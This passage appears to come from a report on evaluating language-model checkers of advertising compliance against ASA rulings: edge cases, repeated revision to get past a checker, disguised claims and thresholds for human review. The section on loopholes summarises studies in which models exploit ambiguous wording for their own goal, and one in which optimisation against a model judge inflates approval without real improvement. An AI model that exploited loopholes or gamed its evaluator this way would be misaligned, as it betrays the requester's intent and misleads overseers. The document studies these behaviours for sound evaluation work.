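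Knowing about the payment still wouldn't have settled the Tony's case before November, because the guidance excluded listings, the rule covered paid ads, and a careful reader could have argued that a paid listing was either one. A checker can now use the ASA's decision as a precedent, but only if someone adds it to the prompt or the model can look it up. Because the rule is so new, a set of precedents can be out of date within weeks. Business Quarter's *ASA ruling exposes interactive advertising risks* (2026) reports that by early December the ASA had also ruled on an interactive ad for KIND snacks.

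### Failing to see what is in the ad

A checker can also reach the wrong verdict because it misses something in the picture. The ASA's enforcement notice cites a 2025 Betway ad in which the Chelsea logo appeared on fans' scarves, lanyards, hats and shirts, and on backdrops around the stadium. The guidance allows limited use of a club's logo to show which team a bet is about, but this ad went well beyond that. Better image recognition would correct a checker that passed the ad because it didn't detect the logos, but not one that detected them and applied the exemption too broadly.

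The same doubt applies to a finding in the Belgian study by Gitu and colleagues, where three of the four models reported brand mascots and other characters less often than the public did. The models may have missed some of the characters, or they may have applied a narrower definition of a character. Those models are also well behind current ones, so testers need to check directly how well each new model detects what an ad shows.

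To separate errors of sight from errors of judgement, a tester can ask the model to list the people, products, logos and text in an ad before telling it which rule is at issue. Someone who hasn't seen the verdict makes the same list by hand. If the model's list omits the deciding detail, the tester supplies the human list and asks for a new verdict. If the new verdict matches the regulator's, this suggests an error of sight. If the model had already listed the detail, or still gets the verdict wrong, the problem is more likely to be its judgement or its knowledge of the rule. The human list should be complete, because a short list that includes the deciding detail would give the answer away.

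The ASA split the work between a model and human experts in a project on people who look under 25, the issue in the Midnite case. Its system collected about 13,000 alcohol and gambling ads from July to November 2025, and an age-prediction model found human faces in 4,841 of them. The model flagged anyone who might be under 30, which left a five-year margin for its mistakes about age, and experts then judged whether the person was, or seemed to be, under 25. The experts used graded ratings instead of yes or no, and 90.6% of the ads with faces ended up "green", meaning that a breach was unlikely (ASA's *The Depiction of Under 25s in Alcohol and Gambling Ads Online* (2026)).

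### Reporting results on edge cases

The difficulty of each case should be measured by how much human assessors disagree, before the model runs. A tester who decides which cases were hard after seeing the model's answers will be tempted to excuse its mistakes. With five assessors, each ad gets a label showing how they voted, either 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2.

These labels are rough. If 80% of all qualified assessors would call an ad a breach, five chosen at random will be unanimous about 33% of the time and split 3–2 about 26% of the time. The labels work better for comparing groups of ads than for deciding whether a particular ad is hard.

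Published criticism of a ruling is a poor substitute for these votes. In August 2026 the law firm Wiggin criticised a ruling against BoyleSports, which had offered free bets and a share of a weekly jackpot to customers who bet on at least four days a week. In *ASA vs gambling promotions* (2026), Wiggin asks where the ASA thinks the line is, and recalls calling an earlier ruling "one of the most startling examples of regulatory overreach". This shows that a competent reader can disagree with the ASA about such offers, but not what share of competent readers would.

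Assessors should also record what made each ad hard, using categories like those in the table at the start of this section, so that the tester can score each type separately. A checker might do well on implied messages and badly on new rules, and a combined score would hide that. But a score based on only a few ads is imprecise. A checker that gets 24 of 30 ads right scores 80%, with a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

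The checker and the assessors should both be able to answer "needs investigation". This covers cases with missing facts, which earlier called for "needs evidence", and ads like "The night of your life", where the assessor has the whole ad but can't settle its meaning. The checker should name the missing fact or the competing readings, because otherwise it could avoid decisions, and never be wrong, by giving this answer for every ad.

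The invented results below are for two checkers on 200 ads. "Wrong" means the checker gave a firm verdict that differed from the regulator's.

| Assessors' votes | Ads | X: needs investigation | X: wrong | Y: needs investigation | Y: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 120 | 4 | 4 | 18 | 1 |
| 4–1 | 50 | 10 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| 3–2 | 30 | 16 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Total | 200 | 30 | 14 | 30 | 14 |

Both checkers return a firm verdict on 170 ads and match the regulator on 156 of them, or 92%. But X refers for investigation 3% of the ads on which the assessors agreed and 53% of those on which they split 3–2, while Y refers ads at about the same rate whether or not the assessors agreed. Y sends staff 18 ads on which the assessors agreed, and returns firm verdicts on 25 of the 30 that divided them most.

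A tester can do something similar with a checker that only answers "breach" or "no breach" by running each ad ten times and counting how often the answer differs from the checker's most common one. This rate should be higher for ads decided 3–2 than for ads decided unanimously. The difference between the two rates matters more than how high either one is, because Nunes and colleagues found that repeated runs of one model vary less than different people's answers.

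This check should also cover each type of edge case. A checker's verdicts on a suggestive slogan may vary, as people's do, while it still passes the Optival ad ten times out of ten because it wasn't given the person's search query.

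## Drafts that keep to the wording and defeat the purpose

Most edge cases arise by accident, but an advertiser can create one deliberately. A letter-only draft is an ad written to satisfy a rule's wording while defeating its purpose, like the alcohol-free beer poster that gave the beer's strength as "1/200". A disguised claim, by contrast, uses altered spelling or images to hide something the rule plainly bans.

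*Mars Wrigley Instagram ad banned* (West, 2026) describes an ASA ruling of 2 December 2026 on an ad that looked compliant at first. The paid Instagram ad showed chocolate chunks, an almond and a peanut, and offered £1 cashback on a multipack of KIND snack bars. People who clicked "Get Offer" saw a second screen over the same picture, which named the only multipack that qualified, Milk and White Chocolate Nut. The Obesity Health Alliance complained under rule 15.19 that this was a paid ad for an identifiable "less healthy" product.

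Mars Wrigley argued that the picture didn't identify any one product, because several KIND bars contain chocolate and nuts. The ASA agreed about the picture but still upheld the complaint, because the second screen named a product that Mars Wrigley accepted was high in fat, salt or sugar. The company had also confirmed that this screen was part of the paid ad. Business Quarter explains that the exemption for brand advertising now has to be assessed against the whole ad, including anything that appears only after a click.

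The ASA could reach this verdict using the ordinary meaning of "identifiable" because it looked at the whole ad. A checker that received only the first screen would have passed the ad, even if it had been told to apply the spirit of the Code.

The ruling still leaves room for a draft that keeps the almond and the peanut but names the multipack only on the advertiser's own website, because the brand exemption disregards linked web pages, as in the Costcutter case. People would disagree about whether that is evasion or brand advertising, which the law deliberately allows. Mars Wrigley told the ASA that it would review its approach so that future promotions didn't identify restricted products, including on later screens.

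The KIND ad was Mars Wrigley's second breach of the rule in 2026. The ASA had already ruled in July against its ad with the cartoon M&M's, seen on 9 January. Nothing suggests that the company was testing the rule, but an advertiser testing it this way would have needed almost 11 months and two public rulings to learn what was wrong with two drafts. A compliance checker could check both drafts privately within a minute.

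### Revising until the draft passes

Suppose a checker misses 20% of letter-only drafts. If an advertiser can keep submitting new versions, and each has the same independent chance of getting through, then:

chance that at least one version passes = 1 − (1 − miss rate)ⁿ

where n is the number of versions. The invented example below has 1,000 advertisers, 100 of whom want to run a letter-only draft. The checker passes 95% of the compliant ads from the other 900 at each attempt.

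| Versions allowed | Compliant ads passed | Letter-only drafts passed | Letter-only share of passed ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 855 | 20 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 898 | 36 | 3.9% |
| 5 | 900 | 67 | 6.9% |
| 10 | 900 | 89 | 9.0% |

With no checker at all, the letter-only share would be 10%, so by the tenth version the checker is removing very little. Its recall on these drafts is 80% in a test that scores each ad once, but it stops only 11% of the determined advertisers over ten attempts. The checker hasn't changed, but the advertisers have discarded the drafts it judged correctly and kept the ones it got wrong.

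The result depends heavily on the assumption of independent chances. Suppose the checker always catches the messages of 50 of the 100 advertisers, however they word them, and misses 40% of versions from the other 50. Its average miss rate on a first submission is still 20%, but no more than 50 advertisers will ever get a message through. The chances may also rise after the first version if the checker explains each rejection, because the advertiser learns what to change.

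A revision can be as small as one word. Asian Trader reports that Radiocentre, the industry body that vets radio ads, cleared a Cadbury Delights ad with the words "contains 91 calories" and didn't notice that the line had become "only 91 calories". The ASA thought listeners would probably take Delights to be a comparable, reduced-calorie alternative to other Cadbury bars, and upheld the complaint. Mondelez said it had meant only to state the calorie content. A checker that verified the number but ignored "only" would have passed both versions.

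### Whether models use loopholes

Language models may be able to find these drafts for advertisers. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) gave models a goal that conflicted with a user's ambiguous request and told them to comply with the request. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and several open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, all well behind today's best.

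In the simplest scenario, a model has a stock of objects, such as gold rings, and has to keep as many as it can. When a user asks for "some", giving one ring arguably fits the wording, but the user almost certainly wants more. Llama 3.1 70B gave a single object in 318 of 480 trials, or 66%. Gemini usually did the same, while the Qwen and DeepSeek models tended to give more.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain these results. When the researchers asked what the user wanted, Llama 70B and Gemini answered "more than one" every time, as did all the other models except three of the smallest. The models that gave one object gave one out of 10,000 as readily as one out of ten, and treated cheap objects no differently from expensive ones. Choi and colleagues would expect people to be more generous when they have little to lose.

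The second set of scenarios used rules of the form "A and B or C", whose meaning depends on which two parts are grouped together. In one card game, a player earns 10 points if a card "is diamond-shaped and has white background or has a letter 'H'", and 90 points otherwise. The card is a black heart with an H. If the H is enough by itself, the player gets 10 points. If the card must also be a diamond, the player gets 90. In its written reasoning, Claude first arrived at 10, then noted that its task was to get as many points as possible, looked for another valid reading and claimed 90.

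The researchers also ran each case with the two payouts swapped, so that a model that always grouped the words the same way would gain nothing on average. Claude gained the most of the three commercial models, followed by Gemini and GPT-4o, but even Claude fell far short of always choosing the better reading. The larger models nearly always followed the rule when it had only one possible meaning.

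A matching set of tax scenarios is weaker evidence. Several models predicted that the government would prefer the client to pay less, sometimes on the grounds that high rates might reduce economic activity. Under that prediction, the model's goal doesn't conflict with the lawmaker's, so choosing the lower rate doesn't clearly exploit a loophole.

The last scenarios were 36 stories that psychologists had written for people. In one, someone asks a worker to put "some paper" in the printer, and the worker can fill it, add one sheet or refuse. The models that had kept most of the rings also tended to choose the single sheet. Unlike people's choices, theirs didn't depend consistently on whether the request came from a boss, a colleague or a subordinate.

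A model told to write the most persuasive ad it can without breaking the Code is in much the same position as the model with the rings. But the experiments gave models a strong reason to look for a loophole, so they are better evidence that a drafting model can exploit one than of how often it would for an ordinary advertiser. More reasoning also didn't always lead to more loopholes. The DeepSeek models reason at length but generally didn't exploit the request for "some".

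### Finding a loophole and catching one

A model that can use a loophole may still fail as a checker. The questions about what the user wanted tested whether a model can distinguish what a request says from what the person meant. In related work summarised by Choi and colleagues, Murthy and colleagues (2023) asked models to rate how much trouble someone would get into for using a loophole, how upset the other person would be and how funny it was, then compared the ratings with people's. In both studies, the researchers had set up the loophole and pointed the model towards it. A checker has to notice a loophole in a stranger's ad without that help, among many ads that have none.

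In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this. They built simulations of 32 real sets of rules, in areas such as finance and healthcare, and left out amendments that had later closed loopholes. They trained an open model, Qwen3-30B, by rewarding it for good outcomes under the original rules, without telling it to look for loopholes. It rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that the amendments had closed. Sampling many answers from the model before this training found 54%, so an advertiser might get most of the benefit of the training by asking an ordinary model repeatedly.

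When the researchers prompted the trained model to criticise its own strategies, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes it had found as exploitative. It reliably caught strategies that contained explicit legal or ethical language, but often missed those that relied on unclear procedures or on how several rules interacted. This is a serious concern for anyone who plans to use the same model to write and check ads. The result doesn't show how well a separate, stronger checker would do with a complete advertising code in its prompt.

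The simulations also added a new rule to close each loophole the model found. In longer runs, later strategies often kept the same underlying trick but looked more compliant with the wording of the new rules. The same could happen if a tester adds a sentence to the checker's prompt every time a draft follows a rule's wording but defeats its purpose.

### Rewriting weak climate disclosures

*Judging It, Washing It* (Chuang, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) pairs a drafting model with a judging model, using GPT-4o-mini, now an old and weak model, for both. Its material comes from CDP, which collects companies' climate disclosures and publishes an "A-List" of leaders.

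The judge scored companies' answers about their emissions targets and progress in two ways. It either rated an answer from 1 to 5, with one good answer for reference, or compared it with 24 others and scored it by the share of comparisons it won. The researchers then told the model to "greenwash" the answers of 100 companies that weren't on the A-List. One version had to keep to the facts and the original length, another only to the facts, and the third had no limits.

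The table shows average scores. "Gap" is the difference between these companies' scores and those of the A-List companies, as a share of the scale.

| Version | Rating (1–5) | Gap, rating | Comparison (0–100) | Gap, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.96 | 0.17 | 48.2 | 0.24 |
| Same facts and length | 3.20 | 0.11 | 50.8 | 0.18 |
| Same facts | 3.52 | 0.03 | 58.7 | 0.11 |
| No limits | 3.59 | 0.02 | 61.8 | 0.08 |

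Ordinary companies and leaders had similar scores to begin with, so the small increases were enough to make them hard to tell apart, even though no answer rose from 1 to 4. With no limits, about an eighth of the original gap remained under the rating method, compared with a third under the comparison method.

Comparison therefore held up better, mainly because it had separated the two groups more widely at the start. The rewriting reduced both gaps by about the same amount. But comparison is harder to use for compliance, because an ad that is better than 24 others may still break the Code, and if all 25 comply, the worst should still pass. A checker could instead compare each draft with one ad that the regulator had cleared and one it had banned on the same point, though Chuang and colleagues didn't test this.

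Some of the increase came from claims the model invented, which a judge that sees only the text can't detect. One company had written, in poor English, that it aimed to cut its use of refrigeration gas by 25%. The version that was supposed to keep to the facts added that the company was "implementing advanced energy-efficient technologies", and the version with no limits also reported a 10% cut already achieved. The version with the same facts and length as the original best tests whether wording alone raised the scores. Its scores rose least, by 6% of the scale for ratings and 2.6% for comparisons, and part of that rise may have been deserved, because the judge was instructed to value clarity.

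The drafting model also had only one attempt and never saw the judge's scores. Repeated revision can have a much larger effect. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a contract-review system in which one model repeatedly revised another's instructions to increase approval by a model judge. The share of explanations that the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because the revisions filled the explanations with vocabulary the judge tended to accept, but the system became no better at finding defects.

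### Measuring the gap between two pass rates

None of these studies, and apparently no other published study, measured what happens when people or models revise ads against a compliance checker. A tester could start with 200 ad briefs. In half of them, the client wants a message that a rule is meant to stop, such as that a beer makes people more attractive, and the drafter has to get it past the checker. In the other half, the client wants an ordinary ad for a similar product, and the drafter has to comply with the rule and its purpose.

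The drafters should have had no part in building the checker. If they are models, they should come from a different developer, since a shared model may have shared blind spots. They submit a draft, read the verdict and the reason for it, and may revise it up to nine times. Once a draft passes, they stop. A panel of people then judges the drafts from several stages of this process, and the tester compares the two pass rates:

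gap after k revisions = checker's pass rate − panel's pass rate

Both rates include the latest draft for every brief, even if the checker still rejects it. Here are invented results for 100 briefs of each type.

| Revisions allowed | Evasive: checker passes | Evasive: panel passes | Gap | Honest: checker passes | Honest: panel passes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 10 | 12 | 64 | 66 | −2 |
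| 2 | 48 | 14 | 34 | 83 | 80 | 3 |
| 5 | 71 | 16 | 55 | 92 | 87 | 5 |
| 9 | 85 | 15 | 70 | 95 | 88 | 7 |

The checker's pass rate rises for both groups, so that rate alone doesn't show whether an advertiser is learning to comply or to get past the checker. The panel's pass rate does show the difference. The honest drafters' ads improve by 22 points with the panel, while the evasive drafters' ads gain only five, despite gaining 63 with the checker.

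The panel shouldn't know the brief, the number of revisions or the checker's verdict, and should see the drafts in random order. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on getting content into AI-generated answers, recommends similar precautions for model judges. As with the beer posters, each assessor should see only one draft from each brief. With four stages and five votes per draft, this requires 20 assessors, each judging 200 ads.

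The gap equals the share of ads that only the checker passed minus the share that only the panel passed, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. A gap of zero could mean perfect agreement or ten mistakes in each direction. The tester should report both shares, which are also needed to calculate the gap's margin of error. If the honest drafters' final gap of seven points comes from nine ads that only the checker passed and two that only the panel passed, the margin of error is about six points either way.

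Some of the gap may be due to chance. A checker that sometimes changes its verdict on an identical ad will eventually pass a bad one if someone submits it often enough. To measure this, the tester can submit each evasive first draft ten times unchanged. If 40 pass at least once, then 40 of the 85 in the table that got through might have done so without clever drafting. Running the checker several times on each draft and using the majority verdict would reduce these random errors, but not consistent ones.

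The rule may also be unclear. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) examined the airline and retail policies that researchers use to test AI agents and found 17 places where the text was ambiguous or didn't address the situation, so the expected action was only one of several valid readings. It is unfair to mark an agent wrong for choosing another. Similarly, a draft that splits the panel 3–2 may be a reasonable use of an unclear rule, so the tester should report such drafts separately from those that all five assessors reject.

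### Feedback also helps honest advertisers

There is still a case for showing advertisers a checker's verdicts before they publish, because most who revise an ad after a warning are presumably trying to comply. In the ASA's alcohol trial, for example, nearly all the problem ads for alcohol-free drinks had only failed to state the drink's strength clearly. A checker that pointed this out would let an advertiser fix the ad in minutes, and advertisers can do little to exploit a rule that requires a number.

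Wahi provides slight evidence that revision can improve results beyond the cases used for it. In the largest set of contract cases, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the cases used for revision and by 10.5 points on held-out cases. The held-out gain is only two cases out of 19, and a model judge scored both sets, so the revisions could still have matched what that judge generally scores highly.

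How much the benefit outweighs the harm depends on what share of the advertisers using the checker are evasive. Suppose the drafters in the invented table represent 900 honest advertisers and 100 evasive ones. Allowing five revisions instead of none produces about 189 more compliant ads from the honest group, but the checker also passes roughly 43 more ads from the evasive group that the panel would reject. If a third of the advertisers were evasive, the two numbers would be about equal.

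In these numbers, one wrongly approved ad cancels out one corrected ad, though the harm of the first may be far from equal to the benefit of the second. The harm also depends on how the approval is used. An evasive advertiser could have published the ad without any checker, so a wrong approval does the most damage when a platform or regulator relies on it and stops reviewing the ad.

Advertisers could revise against one checker as often as they like, then submit the final version once to a second checker that they can't practise on. This would be better than withholding the reasons for a rejection, which would slow evasive drafters but also leave honest ones guessing what to fix. In the earlier example, 89 of the 100 letter-only drafts passed within ten attempts. If the second checker also missed 20% of such drafts, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, only about 18 would pass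 both. Two checkers built on the same model would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the number could be much closer to 89.

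## Claims disguised to get past the checker

A disguised claim breaks both the wording and the purpose of a rule, but in a form that a checker may not recognise. This differs from a letter-only draft, which follows the wording and breaks only the purpose.

In Britain, for example, rule 12.12 of the CAP Code bans advertising prescription-only medicines such as Botox to the public. Undisguised ads are easy to judge because, according to the ASA's *Anti-ageing botulinum toxin products*, almost every reference to Botox in a leaflet, press ad or poster is a clear breach. The Committee of Advertising Practice's *Enforcement Notice* on these treatments also covers names such as "Beautox", hashtags, images, and phrases such as "wrinkle relaxing injections" that can only mean a prescription-only medicine. The rule bans advertising the medicine whatever the clinic calls it, so an ad for "Beautox" breaks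 the rule as written. Even a very literal checker can reach the right verdict if it identifies what the clinic is selling.

A checker also has to recognise when an ad isn't disguising a claim. According to the notice, clinics may be able to promote "a consultation for the treatment of lines and wrinkles", so a checker that flags every mention of wrinkles will wrongly flag some compliant ads. Other terms are too vague to judge from the ad alone. In a case about "Cosmetic Injections", the ASA upheld the complaint after consulting Therapie Clinic's website to see which treatments it offered. A checker without access to the website should answer "needs investigation".

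Sellers disguise claims in a few broad ways. They misspell words, split them, or replace them with words that sound the same. They also replace a banned claim with a euphemism, surround it with harmless everyday language, or move it into a picture and then crop or blur part of the picture. In a video, they can put a claim in the speech and leave it out of the captions and pictures.

### Hidden claims in Chinese product ads

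In *EVADE-Bench* (2025), Xu, Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on product ads from Chinese e-commerce sites. The test set has 2,833 texts and 13,961 images, covering weight loss, body shaping, height growth, men's health, women's health and health supplements. The researchers presented the current version at SIGIR, an information retrieval conference, in July 2026.

The team worked with advertising experts to write rules for each of the six product types, based on Chinese advertising law. A model receives an ad and the rules, then lists every violation it finds or answers that there are none. In an earlier description on the *EVADE* project page, these ads "superficially comply with platform policies", so the set may include some ads that follow the wording of the rules but not their purpose, as well as ads with disguised claims.

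Two measures score the answers:

full accuracy = items where the model lists exactly the same violations as the answer key ÷ all items

partial accuracy = items where the model's list and the key share at least one entry ÷ all items

Suppose the key for an invented slimming tea ad lists two violations, a promise of weight loss and a medical claim.

| Model's answer | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|
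| Weight loss and medical claim | 1 | 1 |
| Weight loss only | 1 | 0 |
| Weight loss, medical claim and doctor's endorsement | 1 | 0 |
| Doctor's endorsement only | 0 | 0 |
| No violation | 0 | 0 |

The answer that lists only a doctor's endorsement would still have sent a bad ad to a reviewer, but it scores no better than passing the ad. Partial accuracy also favors long lists, so a model that listed every violation plus "no violation" would score 100% on every set of ads. Some weaker models combined "no violation" with a violation, although the instructions ruled this out.

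Xu and colleagues consider partial accuracy closer to real moderation, where finding a violation matters more than naming its type. A score based only on whether the model correctly judged if there was a violation would be closer still. Neither of their measures is recall, so the results don't show how many disguised claims each model let through.

### How the models compared with experts

The table shows some of the results, in per cent. With separate rules, a model received only the rules for the type of product in the ad. With merged rules, it received the rules for all six types in one prompt. The merged-rule results shown here are from prompts without examples.

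| Ads | Judge | Separate: partial | Separate: full | Merged: partial | Merged: full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | DeepSeek-R1 | 55 | 25 | 58 | 49 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 53 | 32 | 59 | 54 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 38 | 27 | 52 | 50 |
| | Experts | 69 | 57 | – | – |
| Images | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 | 23 | 65 | 57 |
| | GPT-4o | 58 | 27 | 64 | 58 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52 | 22 | 71 | 54 |
| | Experts | 69 | 51 | – | – |

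With separate rules, the best models scored 10 to 15 points below the experts on partial accuracy and about 25 points below them on full accuracy. The three experts each judged the whole set. They agreed with one another fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.69 for texts and 0.75 for images), but they matched the answer key exactly on only a little over half the items. A model that scores below 100% may therefore be making the same judgements as a competent person.

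Merging the rules lengthened the prompt from about 1,000 to 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and raised the number of categories from about five to 26. Nearly every model still did better, because Xu and colleagues had also combined overlapping rules. They conclude that unclear categories reduce models' performance more than long prompts do.

Some of the gain may come from the scoring, though. Suppose the key lists an exaggerated slimming effect and the model reports a false health benefit. Merging the two categories makes this wrong answer right, even though the model understands the ad no better. The researchers could measure this effect by converting the models' original answers to the merged categories and scoring them again. The experts worked with the separate rules, so GPT-4o's 58% with merged rules doesn't mean it has overtaken their 51%.

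Adding examples of violations and compliant ads to the merged prompt changed most models' scores by less than three points. GPT-4o's full accuracy rose from 58.1% to 59.6%, while Gemini's fell from 54.5% to 51.9%. Two small models had larger drops in partial accuracy, seven points for MiniCPM-V 2.6 and four for Llama 3.1 8B, perhaps because the examples made a long prompt harder to follow.

Reasoning before answering made little difference either in tests on Qwen3 models, which can run with or without it. With separate rules, reasoning lowered Qwen3-32B's partial accuracy from 48.7% to 47.9%. With merged rules, it improved scores by about two points at most.

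### Reading the picture before applying the rule

Many errors began before the models applied any rule. The models missed or misread words in pictures, especially words that sellers had covered or written in unusual lettering. In other cases, they recognised suspicious words but treated the harmless language around them as the ad's real meaning.

Xu and colleagues therefore split the work between two models. One described the image, and the other used the description to decide which rules the image broke. They report notable gains in accuracy. The result fits with the improvement from GUARDEN, the method that divided CAP rules into simple questions about what was in a picture.

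A split can also lose information. If the first model leaves out half-hidden words because they look like decoration, the second cannot recover them. The first model should therefore copy all the text exactly as it appears, including odd spellings, and the tester should compare a sample of its descriptions with the pictures.

### Why the scores aren't ordinary error rates

The researchers started with 25,380 texts and 48,000 images. They sorted each kind into 300 groups of similar items and took up to 60 items from each group. They then discarded every item on which all their models, including the smallest, gave the same answer.

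Most of the discarded ads were presumably easy, so the models would probably do better on ordinary product ads than on this benchmark. But nobody had labelled the ads yet, so the filter could test only whether the models agreed, not whether they were right. It would also have removed any disguise that fooled every model in the same way, so the benchmark may lack some of the most successful disguises.

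The filter can explain only part of the low scores on images. The sampling allowed at most 18,000 images, and 13,961 remained after filtering. Even if GPT-4o had judged every discarded image correctly, its partial accuracy with separate rules would have been about 68% instead of 58%. The filter could have removed a much larger share of the texts.

The models also had a small influence on the answer key. Experts labelled the ads without seeing the models' answers, but a label became final without further review if it matched those of the three strongest models. Otherwise an expert looked at the ad again, and if the new label still didn't match, five experts decided it. Nobody rechecked a mistaken label that the three models shared, so the answer key slightly favours those models.

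### Results on newer models

Most of the 26 models date from 2024 and 2025. In *Yuvion VL*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested several later models on a held-out part of the image set. They averaged full accuracy over three prompts, one with separate rules and two with merged rules. Kimi K2.5 scored 53.4%, GPT-5.4 50.8%, Qwen3.5-Plus 50.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 46.9%. GPT-4o's average on the same prompts, calculated from the original results on all the images, is 48.2%.

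A gain of at most about five points is surprisingly small, given how much models improved at other tasks in that time. Disguised claims may have remained hard, or the answer key may limit how high any model can score, since experts matched it exactly on only half the images. New experts could test which explanation is right by judging the ads on which the later models agreed with each other but not with the key. All four models now have stronger successors, but no scores for them on this benchmark appear to be public.

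### Training on known disguises

Yuvion VL, a model that Qiu and colleagues at Alibaba built for content moderation, scored highest in the same comparison, at 58.9%. It started from an open model that scored 45.2%, and its training included EVADE-Bench's training images. The improvement is good evidence that a model can learn the disguises in this collection and how the experts label them, but weaker evidence that it can recognize new disguises.

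In *BLM-Guard*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to moderate short video ads for Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. Professional moderators had labelled some of the ads, and the platform's automatic rules had flagged others. Popular ads with few complaints served as compliant examples.

The training had two stages. First, a larger model wrote step-by-step explanations. It described the pictures and speech, checked whether they were consistent, looked for violations and gave a verdict. The smaller model learned from about 5,000 of these examples. It then practised on difficult ads, and the training favoured answers that earned a higher reward:

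reward = correct violation + correct format + quality of reasoning

For identifying the violation, an answer earned 1 point if it correctly named both the general problem, such as misleading marketing, and the specific type, such as exaggerated income, or half a point if it got only the general problem right. Another model scored the reasoning, using marking criteria it wrote itself after receiving the correct answer and the platform's guidelines. The platform can therefore change what the training rewards by changing the guidelines, though it still has to retrain the model that gives the answers.

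The original model named both parts correctly for 70% of ads, and this rose to 78% after the first stage. Rewards based on the correct violation raised it to 80%, and adding the reward for reasoning raised it to 91%.

On the simpler question of whether an ad broke any rule, Yang and colleagues report 97.6% precision and 96.2% recall, but their figures for compliant ads are hard to reconcile. The model appears to have cleared about 99% of these ads according to one figure, but only 78% according to another. If 4% of ads were breaches, as in the earlier illustration of the ASA's alcohol trial, precision would be about 74% using the first figure and about 15% using the second.

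The test also can't show how well the model handles new disguises. The ads came from one platform, and the paper doesn't mention reserving later ads, or ads from unfamiliar advertisers, for the test, so the same tricks could appear in both training and test. The team used software to choose video frames for the training examples, which may have made this worse. The software favoured frames that resembled descriptions of seven known risks, so it was less likely to pick a frame that a seller had made look harmless. The paper claims that the model works on policies it hasn't seen, but its text gives no figures for this. The paper's five outside datasets cover pornography, violence, crime and fake news, not advertising rules.

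Other evidence on transfer is mixed. Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) found in *EvoHarmBench* that training small models on past moderation data helped little against newly adapted disguises. Qiu and colleagues trained on public safety data, and scores rose by 4, 11 and 19 points on three test collections from other sources. But the average on Alibaba's own safety tests was almost unchanged, going from 72.8% to 72.6%. The training seems to have helped on similar tests but not much on others.

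Specialised training can also make a model worse at following a changed rule. Qiu and colleagues gave models revised review standards and checked whether they applied them. On Chinese ads and posts that combined images and text, the larger Yuvion model without reasoning scored 48.3%, compared with 58.6% for the model it came from. The version with reasoning improved from 56.0% to 62.5%. Anyone who trains a checker on CAP rulings should therefore test it on a rule that CAP has since amended.

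### Leaving one kind of disguise out

A tester can measure transfer by training a checker on several kinds of disguise and testing it on a kind it wasn't trained on. The test also needs plain versions of the same claims, to show how the checker handles them undisguised, and compliant ads with similar words or pictures. For Botox, the test could include an open offer, a disguised offer, and an ad for a consultation about wrinkles. A panel should confirm that people still understand each disguised version, because wording that nobody understands doesn't convey a claim.

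Here are invented results with 100 ads in each group.

| Ads flagged | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain claims | 92 | 94 |
| Familiar kinds of disguise | 60 | 88 |
| The kind left out | 58 | 64 |
| Compliant look-alikes | 6 | 15 |

A test with only familiar disguises would show a gain of 28 points. On the new kind of disguise, the gain is six points, which could easily be chance with 100 ads, and the checker now wrongly flags nine more compliant ads. The tester should repeat the exercise, leaving out each kind of disguise in turn, because a checker that has learned to read some altered spellings may recognise others but still miss a cropped picture. Advertisers who can resubmit an ad will tend to settle on the kind the checker handles worst, so the lowest result matters more than the average.

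## Deciding which verdicts need a human

The harm from a checker's mistakes depends on how its verdicts are used. A false alarm might waste a few minutes of a regulator's staff time, or it might make an advertiser lose a whole campaign.

| Use | If the checker wrongly flags an ad | If it misses a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Finding ads for staff to review | Someone spends a few minutes on a compliant ad | The ad keeps running, as it would have without the checker |
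| Advising an advertiser before publication | The advertiser changes a compliant ad or asks a person | The advertiser publishes the ad, believing that it complies |
| Issuing a verdict | The regulator bans a compliant ad and names the advertiser | The regulator tells a complainant that nothing is wrong |

Errors are most acceptable when a model is only finding ads for review. The ASA thought its alcohol trial was worthwhile even though about six in ten flags were wrong, but that error rate would be unacceptable in public bans.

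Whether advice needs a human depends largely on whether the advertiser can ignore it. EASA distinguishes copy advice, a non-binding opinion on an ad before its release, from pre-clearance, a compulsory check before publication. If a platform rejects every ad that a checker flags, the checker is doing pre-clearance, even if the platform calls it advice.

An adviser can also send doubtful ads to a person. CAP's Copy Advice team answered 4,343 queries in 2025 and, according to ASA figures, met its 24-hour target in 99% of cases. But a checker that referred 1% of a million ads would send the team another 10,000 queries. The ASA thinks AI search results have reduced traffic to its website, so some advertisers are probably already taking advice from language models.

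### Setting the threshold

Suppose a checker gives each ad a probability p of being a breach. The regulator can pass the ad, ask a person to review it or ban it automatically. If the reviewer always reaches the right answer, the expected costs are:

pass = p × cost of a missed breach

review = cost of a review

ban = (1 − p) × cost of a wrongful ban

The regulator should choose whichever option is cheapest. In 2025, the ASA spent an average of £62 on a complaint that needed no additional investigation, £325 on an informal investigation and £1,227 on a formal one. The £62 figure is a rough guide to the cost of a review, though glancing at a flagged ad should cost less. The example below uses £60 for a review and invented costs of £600 for a missed breach and £3,000 for a wrongful ban.

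| Chance of a breach | Pass | Review | Ban | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | £24 | £60 | £2,880 | Pass |
| 40% | £240 | £60 | £1,800 | Review |
| 99% | £594 | £60 | £30 | Ban |

Review becomes cheaper than passing the ad once the chance of a breach exceeds 10% (£60 ÷ £600), and banning becomes cheaper than review once it exceeds 98% (1 − £60 ÷ £3,000). A person should therefore review every ad whose chance of a breach is between 10% and 98%.

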